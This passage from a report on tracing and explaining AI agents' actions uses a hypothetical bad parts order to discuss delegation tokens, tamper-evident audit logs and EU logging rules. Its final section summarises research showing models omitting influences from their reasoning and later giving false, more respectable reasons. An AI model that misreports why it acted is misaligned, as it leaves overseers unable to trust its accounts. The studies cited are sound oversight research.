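One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A cryptographic owner key would control it, and an agent holding that key could issue tokens giving other agents limited authority, such as to make purchases of up to 100 dollars. A public registry would list each A-corp's human owners and public keys. Any action with a valid signature would count as the A-corp's own, even if a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, although courts could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud.

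That would provide thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself, because agents need money and computing power to achieve anything. An agent in charge of an A-corp would therefore have reason to share control only with agents whose goals matched its own. A-corps whose agents chose badly would waste their assets and fail, and the survivors would tend to behave as single agents with coherent goals.

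The first half of the proposal handles copying well. If the vendor's forty copies all acted for one A-corp, the pump maker could bring a claim against it without finding out which copy was at fault. The second half is more vulnerable because, as with the twins, an owner could put identical copies into two A-corps. If the copies' only goal was for one of them to succeed, a fine on one A-corp would leave the other free to continue. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this, but that depends on how high the cost is.

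Model updates are a similar case. An ordinary company keeps its debts and contracts even when all of its staff change, and an A-corp would keep its own when a provider replaced the model running it. A supplier owed 14,200 euros would still know whom to sue. But the new model might pursue different goals, in which case the A-corp would have the same name and bank account but not the same thick identity. A fine for the old model's conduct would then fall on an agent that had no part in it.

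Under this scheme, even a sub-agent that exists for seconds can easily be traced, since its token leads back to the owner key, but it is hard to deter because it may finish a twenty-second search and achieve its goal long before a court can fine anyone. The managing agent would have to supervise it, which works only if the manager has goals that extend months ahead. Arbel and colleagues give general reasons to expect such goals, along with a simulation in which models respond to changing legal incentives, but no A-corp exists yet to test whether coherent goals would emerge. The nearest precedents for an A-corp are laws in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognise organisations governed by software.

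An A-corp would give the pump maker little thin identity that it doesn't already have. The company is a legal person that can own property and be sued, and it could sign its agents' orders with its own keys. The proposal offers more when an agent deals with strangers and has no obvious company behind it. Because an A-corp could lose property that its agents need, it would also make agents partly accountable in Bovens's sense. They would be open to consequences, but would still not meet his condition that an actor explain and justify what it did.

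### When the principal has gone

An agent can also lose its link to a person when the person's circumstances change. Dana meant her Monday approval to outlast her session, so the agent was right to keep working while she slept. If she moves to the sales department in January, her account stays active, and the agent may be able to keep renewing its tokens and buying parts in her name. But her authority to buy came from her old job and should have ended with it.

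If Dana leaves the company, Marco's team will presumably close her account. As with a withdrawn permission, tokens that agents already hold may keep working until they expire, and a longer chain contains more of them. Expiry doesn't help if a system can obtain new tokens. Under the draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues, an internal system can start a scheduled task on behalf of a user it selects, and each company decides when to allow this. A nightly task could therefore keep obtaining new tokens that named Dana unless the company checked that she still held the relevant position.

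The company could instead let the agent continue in its own name. In Raut's design, an agent that works independently becomes the subject of the token, and the "act" field disappears. This is more accurate than naming someone who has left, but the token then identifies no human.

A better default would be for an agent's authority to end when the reason for it ends. The agent could then continue only if someone who currently has the right to grant that authority granted it again. Dana's successor should not inherit the agent automatically, because the successor may never have read its instructions. But stopping an agent abruptly can cause harm, for instance if a supplier has shipped goods and is waiting for payment. To limit that harm, the company could let the agent complete or cancel existing orders until a fixed date, but not place new ones.

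Liu and colleagues set a stricter rule for the whole chain. The service must check that nobody has revoked the original token, and it must reject the chain if any agent's identity credential has expired or been revoked. This would stop sub-agents from acting after their authority had ended, but it could also stop legitimate work. If a sub-agent in the middle of the chain finished its task and let its credential expire, every agent after it would lose its authority even though Dana's permission was still valid. The signed records should be kept in either case, since an investigator may need proof of a delegation long after it has ended.

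An A-corp would keep running by design. If its owner died, it would presumably pass to an heir like any other property, though Arbel and colleagues want changes of ownership to take effect only once they are publicly recorded. The heir might then own an enterprise whose agents were still placing orders under instructions the heir had never seen. The heir's name would be in the registry, but whether the heir could explain the orders would depend on the records the previous owner had kept.

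## What must be recorded so that someone can later explain an action?

Security auditors, drug inspectors and financial regulators reconstructed actions from computer records long before AI agents existed. Their rules differ because each guards against a particular failure, such as a secretly altered laboratory result or a trade that nobody admits deciding to make. The records of an agent's actions can fail in the same ways.

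### What older rules were designed to prove

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies, and many companies also follow it. Its control on the content of audit records, AU-3, requires each record to include the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the "identity of any individuals, subjects, or objects/entities associated with the event". NIST's definition of a "subject" includes processes and devices as well as people, so the control already fits an AI agent. An investigator should be able to establish from these records what happened and who or what was involved, but not necessarily why, because AU-3 doesn't require a reason for the event.

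The time stamp control, AU-8, requires Coordinated Universal Time or a known offset from it, so that investigators can put events from different systems in order. Suppose the search vendor's log shows the sub-agent returning a supplier at 01:09, and the pump maker's log shows the order at 02:14. If the vendor logs in universal time and the pump maker in Central European Time, the events were five minutes apart, even though their time stamps differ by 65 minutes.

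Two more controls concern whether the log can be trusted. AU-9 requires organisations to protect it from "unauthorized access, modification, and deletion". AU-10, on non-repudiation, requires "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed an action. The phrase in brackets fits Dana's purchasing agent quite well. However, each organisation chooses which actions AU-10 covers.

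A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration to approve its drug has a motive to improve a bad test result after the fact. The agency's rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, therefore require "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. Under the same rules, "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information," so an inspector can see the original result next to the corrected one. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record it describes.

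The pump maker doesn't make drugs, but it would benefit from the same rule. If its supplier register overwrites the old list, nobody can later tell which suppliers were approved on the night of the order. A register that keeps every version would show Tuesday's removal as a dated entry and preserve the earlier list.

Part 11 also requires a signed record to show "the meaning (such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship) associated with the signature". Dana's click on Monday has no such label. It might have meant that she had reviewed the agent's instructions, or only that she wanted the agent connected to the order system. She could be asked to defend quite different things depending on which she meant.

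Financial regulators in the European Union came closest to the problem of agents, because software was already making trading decisions. Under the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, investment firms must report their transactions and identify the people and algorithms "responsible for the investment decision and the execution of the transaction". The reports help regulators detect market abuse, which requires knowing whether the same trader or program was responsible for a series of suspicious trades. The detailed rules require each algorithm to have a label that is "unique for each set of code or trading strategy". That is stricter than the AIMS identifier for agents, which might stay the same when an agent's language model changes.

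In these reports, "responsible" only identifies what made the decision. A regulator would still have to ask the firm about an algorithm's trade. When several people make a decision together, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. This rule is a useful precedent for agents because it makes the firm decide how to assign primary responsibility before anything goes wrong.

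### Detecting a changed entry

Access rights protect a log only as well as the people who administer it. If Marco's team can edit the order log, an outsider has to take their word that they haven't. A hash chain makes edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the same text always gives the same fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint hᵢ is calculated from the new entry eᵢ and the fingerprint before it:

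hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

A toy version of H, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts with a fingerprint of zero.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search returns supplier 417 | 7 × 0 + 417 = 417 | 417 |
| 2. Agent prepares an order for 14,200 euros | 7 × 417 + 14,200 = 17,119 | 119 |
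| 3. Order system assigns number 8056 | 7 × 119 + 8,056 = 8,889 | 889 |

Suppose somebody edits entry 1 on Friday so that it shows supplier 352, which is still approved. The fingerprint of entry 1 should now be 352, but the log has 417. If the editor corrects that, the fingerprint of entry 2 changes from 119 to 664, and correcting that changes the fingerprint of entry 3 from 889 to 704. Anyone who edits an entry must therefore also change its fingerprint and every fingerprint after it.

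The toy function is easy to defeat, because supplier 1417 would give the same fingerprint as supplier 417. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

A more serious weakness, which SHA-256 does not fix, is that an editor who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint and produce a consistent new chain, ending in 704. Only someone who noted the original ending, 889, beforehand can tell that the log has changed.

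With a transparency log, an independent party does that job. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes one for the records of AI agents. The pump maker, or a service that keeps its records, would sign a statement containing the 889 and send it to the transparency log. The operator adds the statement to a list that can only grow and returns a receipt that ties the statement to its place in the list. If the pump maker's log ends in 704 a month later, an auditor with the receipt can show that it is not the log the company registered.

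Such logs commonly arrange their fingerprints in a tree, combining them in pairs, level by level, until one fingerprint covers every entry. An auditor can confirm that an entry is in the tree using roughly one fingerprint per level, or about 20 for a million entries. Auditors can also compare the top fingerprints they each received, which would expose an operator who showed different histories to different people. If this still requires too much trust in one operator, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several logs and checking that the logs agree.

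The statement can keep the order private by containing only a fingerprint, with the conversation and the amounts stored elsewhere under the company's control. It would still show that something happened at 02:14, but who may see the rest is a separate question.

### Entries that were missing or false from the start

Hashing cannot reveal that an entry was never made. If the sub-agent never recorded which supplier list it used, the log will lack the one fact that matters, even if it is intact and independently witnessed. Numbering the entries would expose a deletion but not an event that was never logged, because that event would not have received a number.

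The log preserves false entries as faithfully as true ones. Suppose the sub-agent writes "checked against current supplier list" when it has checked an out-of-date copy. The receipt will prove that the sentence existed on Thursday, but not that it was true.

Records can also be altered before they are registered. If the pump maker registered its records only at midnight, whoever controlled the log would have almost 22 hours to rewrite the entries for the 02:14 order without leaving a trace. Kühlewind and Birkholz want records of consequential actions registered before they leave the systems that produced them, or as soon as a network connection is available.

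The main remedy for missing and false entries is a second record kept by someone else, preferably someone with different interests. If the supplier's log contained an order that the pump maker's log lacked, the omission would be obvious.

### Seven fields for an agent's actions

The AIMS draft sets a minimum for agents in particular. Kasselman and colleagues require logs that are durable and tamper-evident, and they treat them as a security control rather than a convenience for engineers. At a minimum, the logs must record:

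- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system for which the agent acts, if there is one
- the resource or tool involved
- the action requested, and whether it was authorised
- the time, and an identifier that links the entry to the rest of the transaction or request
- any security check or risk rating that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of access or other corrective step, and its cause

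For the 02:14 order, the pump maker could fill in every applicable field correctly and still not know why the agent chose a supplier that the company had dropped, because the fields mostly document access. Kasselman and colleagues want auditors to be able to trace "why access changed over time", but that wouldn't explain why an agent with unchanged access used it badly. Their broader recommendation, that operators should be able to reconstruct the complete chain of a task including intermediate calls, would come closer, but unlike the seven fields it is a "should" rather than a "must".

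They also want a company's access policies kept in a form that people can review, with each version identified. Otherwise, if the head of purchasing lowers the limit to 5,000 euros after the bad order, someone who looks up the limit in January might conclude that the agent exceeded it.

The log should not contain the token itself. Kasselman and colleagues repeat existing advice to record a token's identifier or fingerprint instead, because a thief who found a working bearer token in a log could use it.

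### Separate records of the same event

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's opening example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Any of the three agents could be at fault. Each company may have a log, but unless the logs can be matched to one another, the user doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

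The proposed solution starts with separate records. The user's side records what the person asked for and approved, the agent records its decisions and handovers, and each outside service records the requests it receives. This avoids the need for a central observer who sees everything and prevents any single participant from controlling the whole account.

The draft sorts these records into four types. Interaction records contain prompts, replies, approvals and refusals. They can also include the model's reasoning text where the model exposes it, though whether that text is reliable evidence is disputed. Action records describe what happened in an outside system. Delegation records show who gave what authority to whom, and under what limits. Authorisation transition records show how permissions changed, including when somebody granted, narrowed or withdrew them. An auditor can work out what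 an agent was allowed to do at any moment by replaying the authorisation transition records in order.

A shared context holds the records together. It contains an identifier for the whole workflow, a reference to a preceding event, and the identities of the actor and the party it acts for. It travels with each request, in the token or in the headers of a web message. In the draft's format, the order system's record of the bad order might look like this, with the permissions left out:

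```
{
  "event_id": "act-0214",
  "trace_id": "overnight-run-1119",
  "parent_id": "act-0209",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-19T01:14:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "purchasing-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "dana" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "pumpmaker-orders",
    "operation": "create_order"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["dana", "purchasing-agent"]
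}
```

The delegation chain omits the sub-agent, as the order token did. But "parent_id" can point to the search result from 02:09, and "trace_id" is the same in both records, so an investigator who starts from the order can find the search. The draft's examples allow only one parent, which is a little awkward because the order depended on both Dana's instruction and the search.

The draft's examples happen to show how records that look unremarkable separately can raise questions when joined. At 10:00, an agent creates a calendar event for a user. At 10:01, the agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email. At 10:02, the user extends the permission from reading the calendar to writing to it. The examples only illustrate the format, but they all carry the same workflow identifier. If they came from a real run, an auditor would want to know how the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes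 before the user allowed it, and where it got the authority over email that it passed on.

### Why an agent's own log is not enough

An agent that records itself "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party", according to Kühlewind and Birkholz. Suppose the supplier sues for its 14,200 euros and the pump maker produces a log, signed with the agent's key, in which the agent made the order conditional on an inspection. The signature proves only that something holding the agent's key signed the entry. The supplier has no reason to accept the log, because the pump maker controls it along with the agent and the key, and could have left out an inconvenient entry or had a convenient one signed later.

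The same log is much better evidence against the pump maker. If it shows an unconditional order, the company can hardly object that its own agent's signed record is unreliable. A self-kept log is therefore useful mostly to the other party in a dispute.

Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want a separate auditing service to sign and register the records. They also want each tool or service to record the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. Their draft's overview says the agent produces the action records, but the detailed description says they are produced at the boundary where the action took effect. For the pump maker, the order system's record of the order is clearly better to have than the agent's account of it.

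The separation can be looser when less is at stake. One option is for each agent to keep its own store of records and send copies to the store of the agent it is dealing with. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this requires more trust in each party than an independent store would. But if the vendor held a copy of the pump maker's records from Thursday, the pump maker could not rewrite them on Friday without creating a mismatch between the two copies.

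A record can also include attestation, which is evidence of what software was running, and in what configuration, when the agent acted. A transparency log doesn't provide this evidence, since it shows only that a record existed at a certain time. Attestation would help if someone had replaced an agent's model without changing the agent's identifier. If a record has no attestation, that can be noted too.

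The draft lists some cases that remain unsolved. A hostile service may refuse to record what happened, or all the operators may collude. Even a complete record of a badly aligned model's conduct does not improve the model.

Existing products can already do parts of this. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) deals with an AI agent that works on an engineer's laptop, where the log of the company's Amazon cloud account can't distinguish the agent's activity from the engineer's. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already put a session identifier where the tools they launch can read it. Steele proposes that the company's login system copy details like this into the token, and a recent Amazon feature then carries them through to the cloud log. Someone investigating a deleted storage folder could then find the session in which an agent deleted it. The method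 relies on agents not hiding what they are. Steele considers that a fair assumption for ordinary agents, but the method would be a poor defence against malicious software.

### The records of the 02:14 order

If everyone in Dana's case had kept proper records, an investigator could assemble the following. Times are local to the pump maker.

| When | Who keeps the record | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
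| Monday 10:05 | Authorisation server | Authorisation transition | Dana lets the purchasing agent create orders of up to 20,000 euros |
| Monday 10:06 | Dana's conversation with the agent | Interaction | "Approved suppliers only" |
| Tuesday 15:30 | Supplier register | Outside the four types | Supplier 417 removed; list version 88 replaces version 87 |
| Thursday 02:03 | Purchasing agent | Delegation | Supplier search handed to the vendor's sub-agent, with permission to read the parts database |
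| Thursday 02:05 | Parts database | Action | Sub-agent reads the specifications |
| **Thursday 02:09** | **Vendor's sub-agent** | **Action** | **Search run on list version 87; returns supplier 417 (exposes the stale list)** |
| Thursday 02:10 | Authorisation server | Authorisation transition | Token for the order system issued to the agent on Dana's behalf |
| Thursday 02:14 | Order system | Action | Order 8056 created: supplier 417, 14,200 euros |

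An investigator could compare Tuesday's entry with the order and see that the order was outside Dana's mandate. Only the entry from 02:09 shows how that happened, because it includes the version of the list. Without the version number, the entry would read "search returns supplier 417", which is true but doesn't explain why the order was outside the mandate.

Neither AIMS nor the examples in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft require that number. Somebody has to think of such details in advance, and a reasonable rule would be to record the version of any outside data on which an agent's choice depends. The vendor may not want to hand over its data, but a fingerprint of it would be enough. If the fingerprint of the vendor's list matched that of version 87 in the pump maker's register, that would settle the question.

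Tuesday's entry is also not part of any agent's workflow, so it would not carry Thursday's workflow identifier, and a search for that identifier would miss it. Someone would find the entry only if they suspected the list and checked it.

The 02:09 entry is also the most likely to be missing, because it sits in the vendor's systems. Kühlewind and Birkholz want records of such a crossing to be detailed enough that an auditing service on either side can understand them without access to the other side's systems. The pump maker's delegation record from 02:03 would at least show whom to ask.

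### The attempt to form an IETF working group

Separate companies' records can be combined only if they share a common format, and the IETF has not yet decided who should write one. In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz circulated a charter for a working group called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). The group would have produced an architecture, a data model for the records, extensions to protocols such as OAuth, and advice on operating the resulting system. Each company would still have set its own audit policies, including what to record and for how long.

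The formal step was a request for a "birds of a feather" session, where IETF participants discuss whether a subject deserves a working group. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) expected about 100 people and listed six existing groups whose technology overlapped with the proposal. The request was first filed on 22 May and marked as declined on 6 July. Its public history gives no reason. The overlap may have played a part, but that is a guess.

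The session took place after all (Flanagan, 2026), at the IETF meeting of 14–20 November in San Francisco. Its agenda allowed 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of particular technical solutions. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan worries that the identifiers used to trace agents could let different services piece together what a person is doing.

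The agenda ended with questions to the room, which is how the IETF usually gauges support for a new group. The IETF does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. The architecture draft remains an individual proposal and expires on 11 March 2027 unless Kühlewind and Birkholz renew it.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. Under Article 12, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

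Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, and has no list like the AIMS one for high-risk systems in general. The biometric logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and "the identification of the natural persons involved in the verification of the results". So the law requires a record naming the humans who checked a result, but only for a very narrow class of systems.

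Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26 requires the deployer to do so too. Each must keep only the logs it controls, for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a high-risk agent consulted an outside sub-agent, the deployer would therefore not have to keep the sub-agent's logs and might have no right to see them.

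These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the European Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026, delayed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

An agent that buys pump parts is very unlikely to count as high-risk, so none of this would require the pump maker to record the 02:14 order. If the company used a similar agent to screen job applicants, it probably would have to keep the logs, though six months could be too short because a rejected applicant might complain after that.

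## Can the agent's own account of its reasons be relied on?

Even complete records might not show why the agent picked supplier 417 over other suppliers. The head of purchasing could ask it. Suppose the agent replies, "The supplier was approved." The company had removed the supplier two days earlier, so the reply is false and doesn't justify the order. It could still correctly explain the order, because the agent may have chosen supplier 417 after reading somewhere that it was approved.

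People use "the agent's explanation" to mean several things. One is the reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, that many models write before they act. Another is an answer the model writes after the event, such as the reply to the head of purchasing. The term can also mean an outsider's reconstruction of the reasons, based on what the agent read, which tools it called, and what it does when someone runs it again.

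Researchers call an account faithful if it reflects what caused the model's output. A sensible account can still be unfaithful. If the agent picked supplier 417 because it came first in the search results, the explanation "the supplier was approved" would leave out the main reason, even if it were true.

### Hints that the models did not mention

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic in 2025, set the pattern for many later experiments. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a sign of which answer the user favoured. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The texts that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed account may still leave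 out what influenced the answer.

A reader may not notice when a model's written reasoning misstates how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, including an intermediate value of 0.8. An analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the 4 and chosen the 0.8 to reach that answer.

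Those two models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found disclosure rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

The results also depend heavily on the method of measurement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double the earlier figure for the same model. When Young classified one set of 10,276 responses in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. These percentages show that omissions are common, even in fairly recent models, but they vary too much with the method to be read as the probability that a particular agent is giving its real reasons.

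Young also found that models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning text about 87.5% of the time, but in the answer shown to the user only about 28.6% of the time. Someone who reads only the agent's final message could therefore miss an influence that the reasoning text records.

### When the influence comes from a tool

Dana's agent got the supplier's name from a sub-agent, not from Dana. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) has the closest evidence on this kind of influence. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle refugees, along with signs of what the user thought. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. They then checked whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor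 the answer to the user's views.

All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when a summary stated it.

A low recording rate matters less if the model rarely follows the information in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a model followed the preference without recording the decision:

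unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

For example, a model that follows the preference in half of all cases and fails to record 40% of those decisions has a rate of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. On this measure, too, every model did worse with tools, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

As a remedy, Gema and colleagues told models to say where each relevant fact came from and how it affected the answer. The gap in openness between tools and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about user messages, so a company that adds such an instruction should check that it helps.

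Unlike in Dana's case, the researchers in the experiment wrote the tool call themselves, and the information concerned a user's opinions, which a model has no instruction to follow. Dana had told the agent to use approved suppliers, so its reasoning text would probably mention approval more readily, but it might be much less likely to mention that supplier 417 came first in the results.

### Asking afterwards

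In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting a reason in a model's reasoning text would change its answer. In one example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted a sentence about avoiding Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Across 50 such questions, the expected name normally appeared more than 99% of the time. When they inserted a plausible reason for leaving it out, it appeared only 7% to 44% of the time, depending on the model.

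The researchers then asked the models why they had left the name out. Qwen3-8B gave the planted reason in 14% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 35% and Qwen3-235B in 71%. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, the rates fell to 1%, 5% and 18%. The models usually offered more respectable reasons, such as wanting to represent a range of fields.

These rates are lower bounds, because Hao and colleagues counted only answers that gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. Models also don't normally have sentences inserted into their reasoning. Still, the experiment supports using reasoning text as evidence, because the planted text clearly affected the output. It also casts doubt on the later answers, which often replaced the known cause with something else.

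An agent asked later to explain an action may no longer have access to the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes conversations in which a model's inputs and outputs carry over from one step to the next but its reasoning is discarded. A model questioned under those conditions has to infer its reasons from the conversation, much as an outsider would, and can get them wrong.

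### Evidence that explanations are informative

Models' explanations can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model might assess a patient's risk of heart disease and explain its answer. Other AI models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

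(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved. If accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, for example, the score would be 10/30, or a third.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The reasoning text gave similar results.

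But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every observer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car's path, it swerved into the men.

Reasoning text also tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to do the task, according to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). If the purchasing agent had to compare prices, delivery times and technical specifications, its text would probably contain much of the real comparison. But it could have settled on supplier 417 before writing any reasoning if it simply took the first approved name. The paper also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

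An investigator can learn more by asking the agent what would have changed its decision, because someone can test the reply. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) checked whether, when models proposed changes to their inputs, those changes altered their answers. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point increase in the success rate, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among proprietary models, so a company shouldn't assume that a bigger model will explain itself better.

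### What deployers actually receive

Many of these experiments used open-weight models because their full reasoning text is available. Companies that use the main laboratories' hosted models generally get much less. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but current Claude models omit it by default. OpenAI also withheld the raw text and offered summaries on request as of June 2026, when its guide covered GPT-5.5. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes the text available to developers as summaries, and Google Cloud's *Thinking* warns that some responses include no summary. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do provide the raw text, according to the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

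If the pump maker's agent ran on a current Claude model and Marco's team had left the default setting in place, the company would have only an encrypted copy of the reasoning text for the 02:14 order, which it couldn't open. Companies that want reasoning summaries as evidence need to turn them on before anything goes wrong.

A summary can also leave out things that the full reasoning text included. If it didn't mention the order of the search results, the head of purchasing couldn't tell whether the purchasing agent's model or the summarising model had left that out. Even the full text can be hard to follow. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat denser than that of earlier models and contained more jargon.

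Asking the agent to write out its reasoning in its reply may not work either. Anthropic warns that several current models might refuse requests that try to draw out their internal reasoning. An ordinary question about a purchase seems unlikely to trigger a refusal, but a demand for the original reasoning word for word might.

The laboratories have commercial and security motives for these limits. Anthropic explains in *Preserved thinking* that it wants to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's reasoning. That may be a good reason, but the limits leave a deployer with less evidence when it has to explain an agent's action.

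### Testing "the supplier was approved"

The agent's reply contains a claim about the supplier and an implied claim about why the agent chose it. The supplier register settles the first, since supplier 417 came off the list on Tuesday, but the second takes more work to check.

An investigator can start with the tool-call records. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that such records link each tool's inputs and output to whatever later used the output. For the 02:14 order, the records should contain the sub-agent's reply and show whether the purchasing agent itself checked the register before ordering.

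If the sub-agent described supplier 417 as approved and the purchasing agent didn't check, the purchasing agent's later answer was consistent with the information it had, although that information was wrong. If the sub-agent gave only a name, the purchasing agent had no evidence of approval and either assumed it or invented the reason afterwards. If the purchasing agent opened the register and received the current list, its answer contradicted what it had read.

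The records alone can't show whether approval made a difference. To test this, the investigator has to rerun the agent with something changed. The investigator should keep everything before the decision the same, change only what the model sees at that point, and run both versions many times. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) recommends against repeating the whole task, because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons.

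Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used repeated runs to investigate why the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code. It made the error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two misleading labels in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An investigation by their automated system costs roughly one to two dollars. Investigating a purchasing agent this way would take more work to set up, but the cost of running the model would be small compared with a 14,200-euro order.

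In the simplest rerun, the pump maker would give the sub-agent the corrected supplier list, so that supplier 417 no longer appeared in its reply. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses a similar method, deleting one document from an agent's search results and replaying the run from there. If the purchasing agent then ordered from another supplier, the company would have good evidence that the old list led to the bad order. But the rerun wouldn't test the agent's stated reason, because an agent that ignored approval would also be unlikely to order from a supplier it hadn't seen.

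To test the stated reason, the investigator should leave supplier 417 in the reply and change only its status. Suppose the reply had listed two suppliers at similar prices, and 30 runs of each version gave these invented results:

| Sub-agent's reply | Orders from supplier 417 |
|---|---|
| As on Thursday: 417 first, 352 second, both marked approved | 28 of 30 |
| Same order, but 417 marked as removed on 17 November | 1 of 30 |
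| Both marked approved, but 352 first | 4 of 30 |

The second row supports the agent's answer, because the agent nearly always avoided supplier 417 when it could see that the company had removed it. The third row shows that the agent was mostly taking the first approved name. Its answer left this out, and the head of purchasing would want to know it before letting the agent place another order. If the agent had still chosen supplier 417 in 26 of 30 runs despite seeing that it had been removed, approval could hardly have been its reason. Smaller differences would be weaker evidence. For example, results of 18 and 14 could easily be due to chance.

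Rerunning can also show where in the chain the decision happened. Shah (2026) warns in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the decision was made. Having an AI model read the log is a weak substitute, since Shah reports that the best such methods find the right step only about 14% of the time on one benchmark. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if replacing it and rerunning everything after it changes the outcome. The sub-agent's reply may well meet that definition, but the definition covers only causation and doesn't identify who must give an explanation.

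A rerun needs the same model and settings, and a copy of the order system so that the test doesn't order real parts. Anthropic's newest models return an error if someone keeps an earlier piece of reasoning but edits the messages that led to it. Changing only the sub-agent's reply and letting the model rewrite everything after it should avoid this problem. Changing Dana's original instruction would mean dropping the reasoning that followed it, which would make the rerun less exact. On some Claude models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it, so an outside auditor might need the pump maker to run the test. Even a perfect rerun shows only how the agent tends to behave, which is strong but not conclusive evidence about Thursday's decision.

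### What Dana may rest on the agent's word

The agent's answer is a good lead. It could prompt Dana to check the supplier's status and find the outdated list within minutes. She could also repeat the answer to the head of purchasing, as long as she said that it came from the agent and what she had done to check it.

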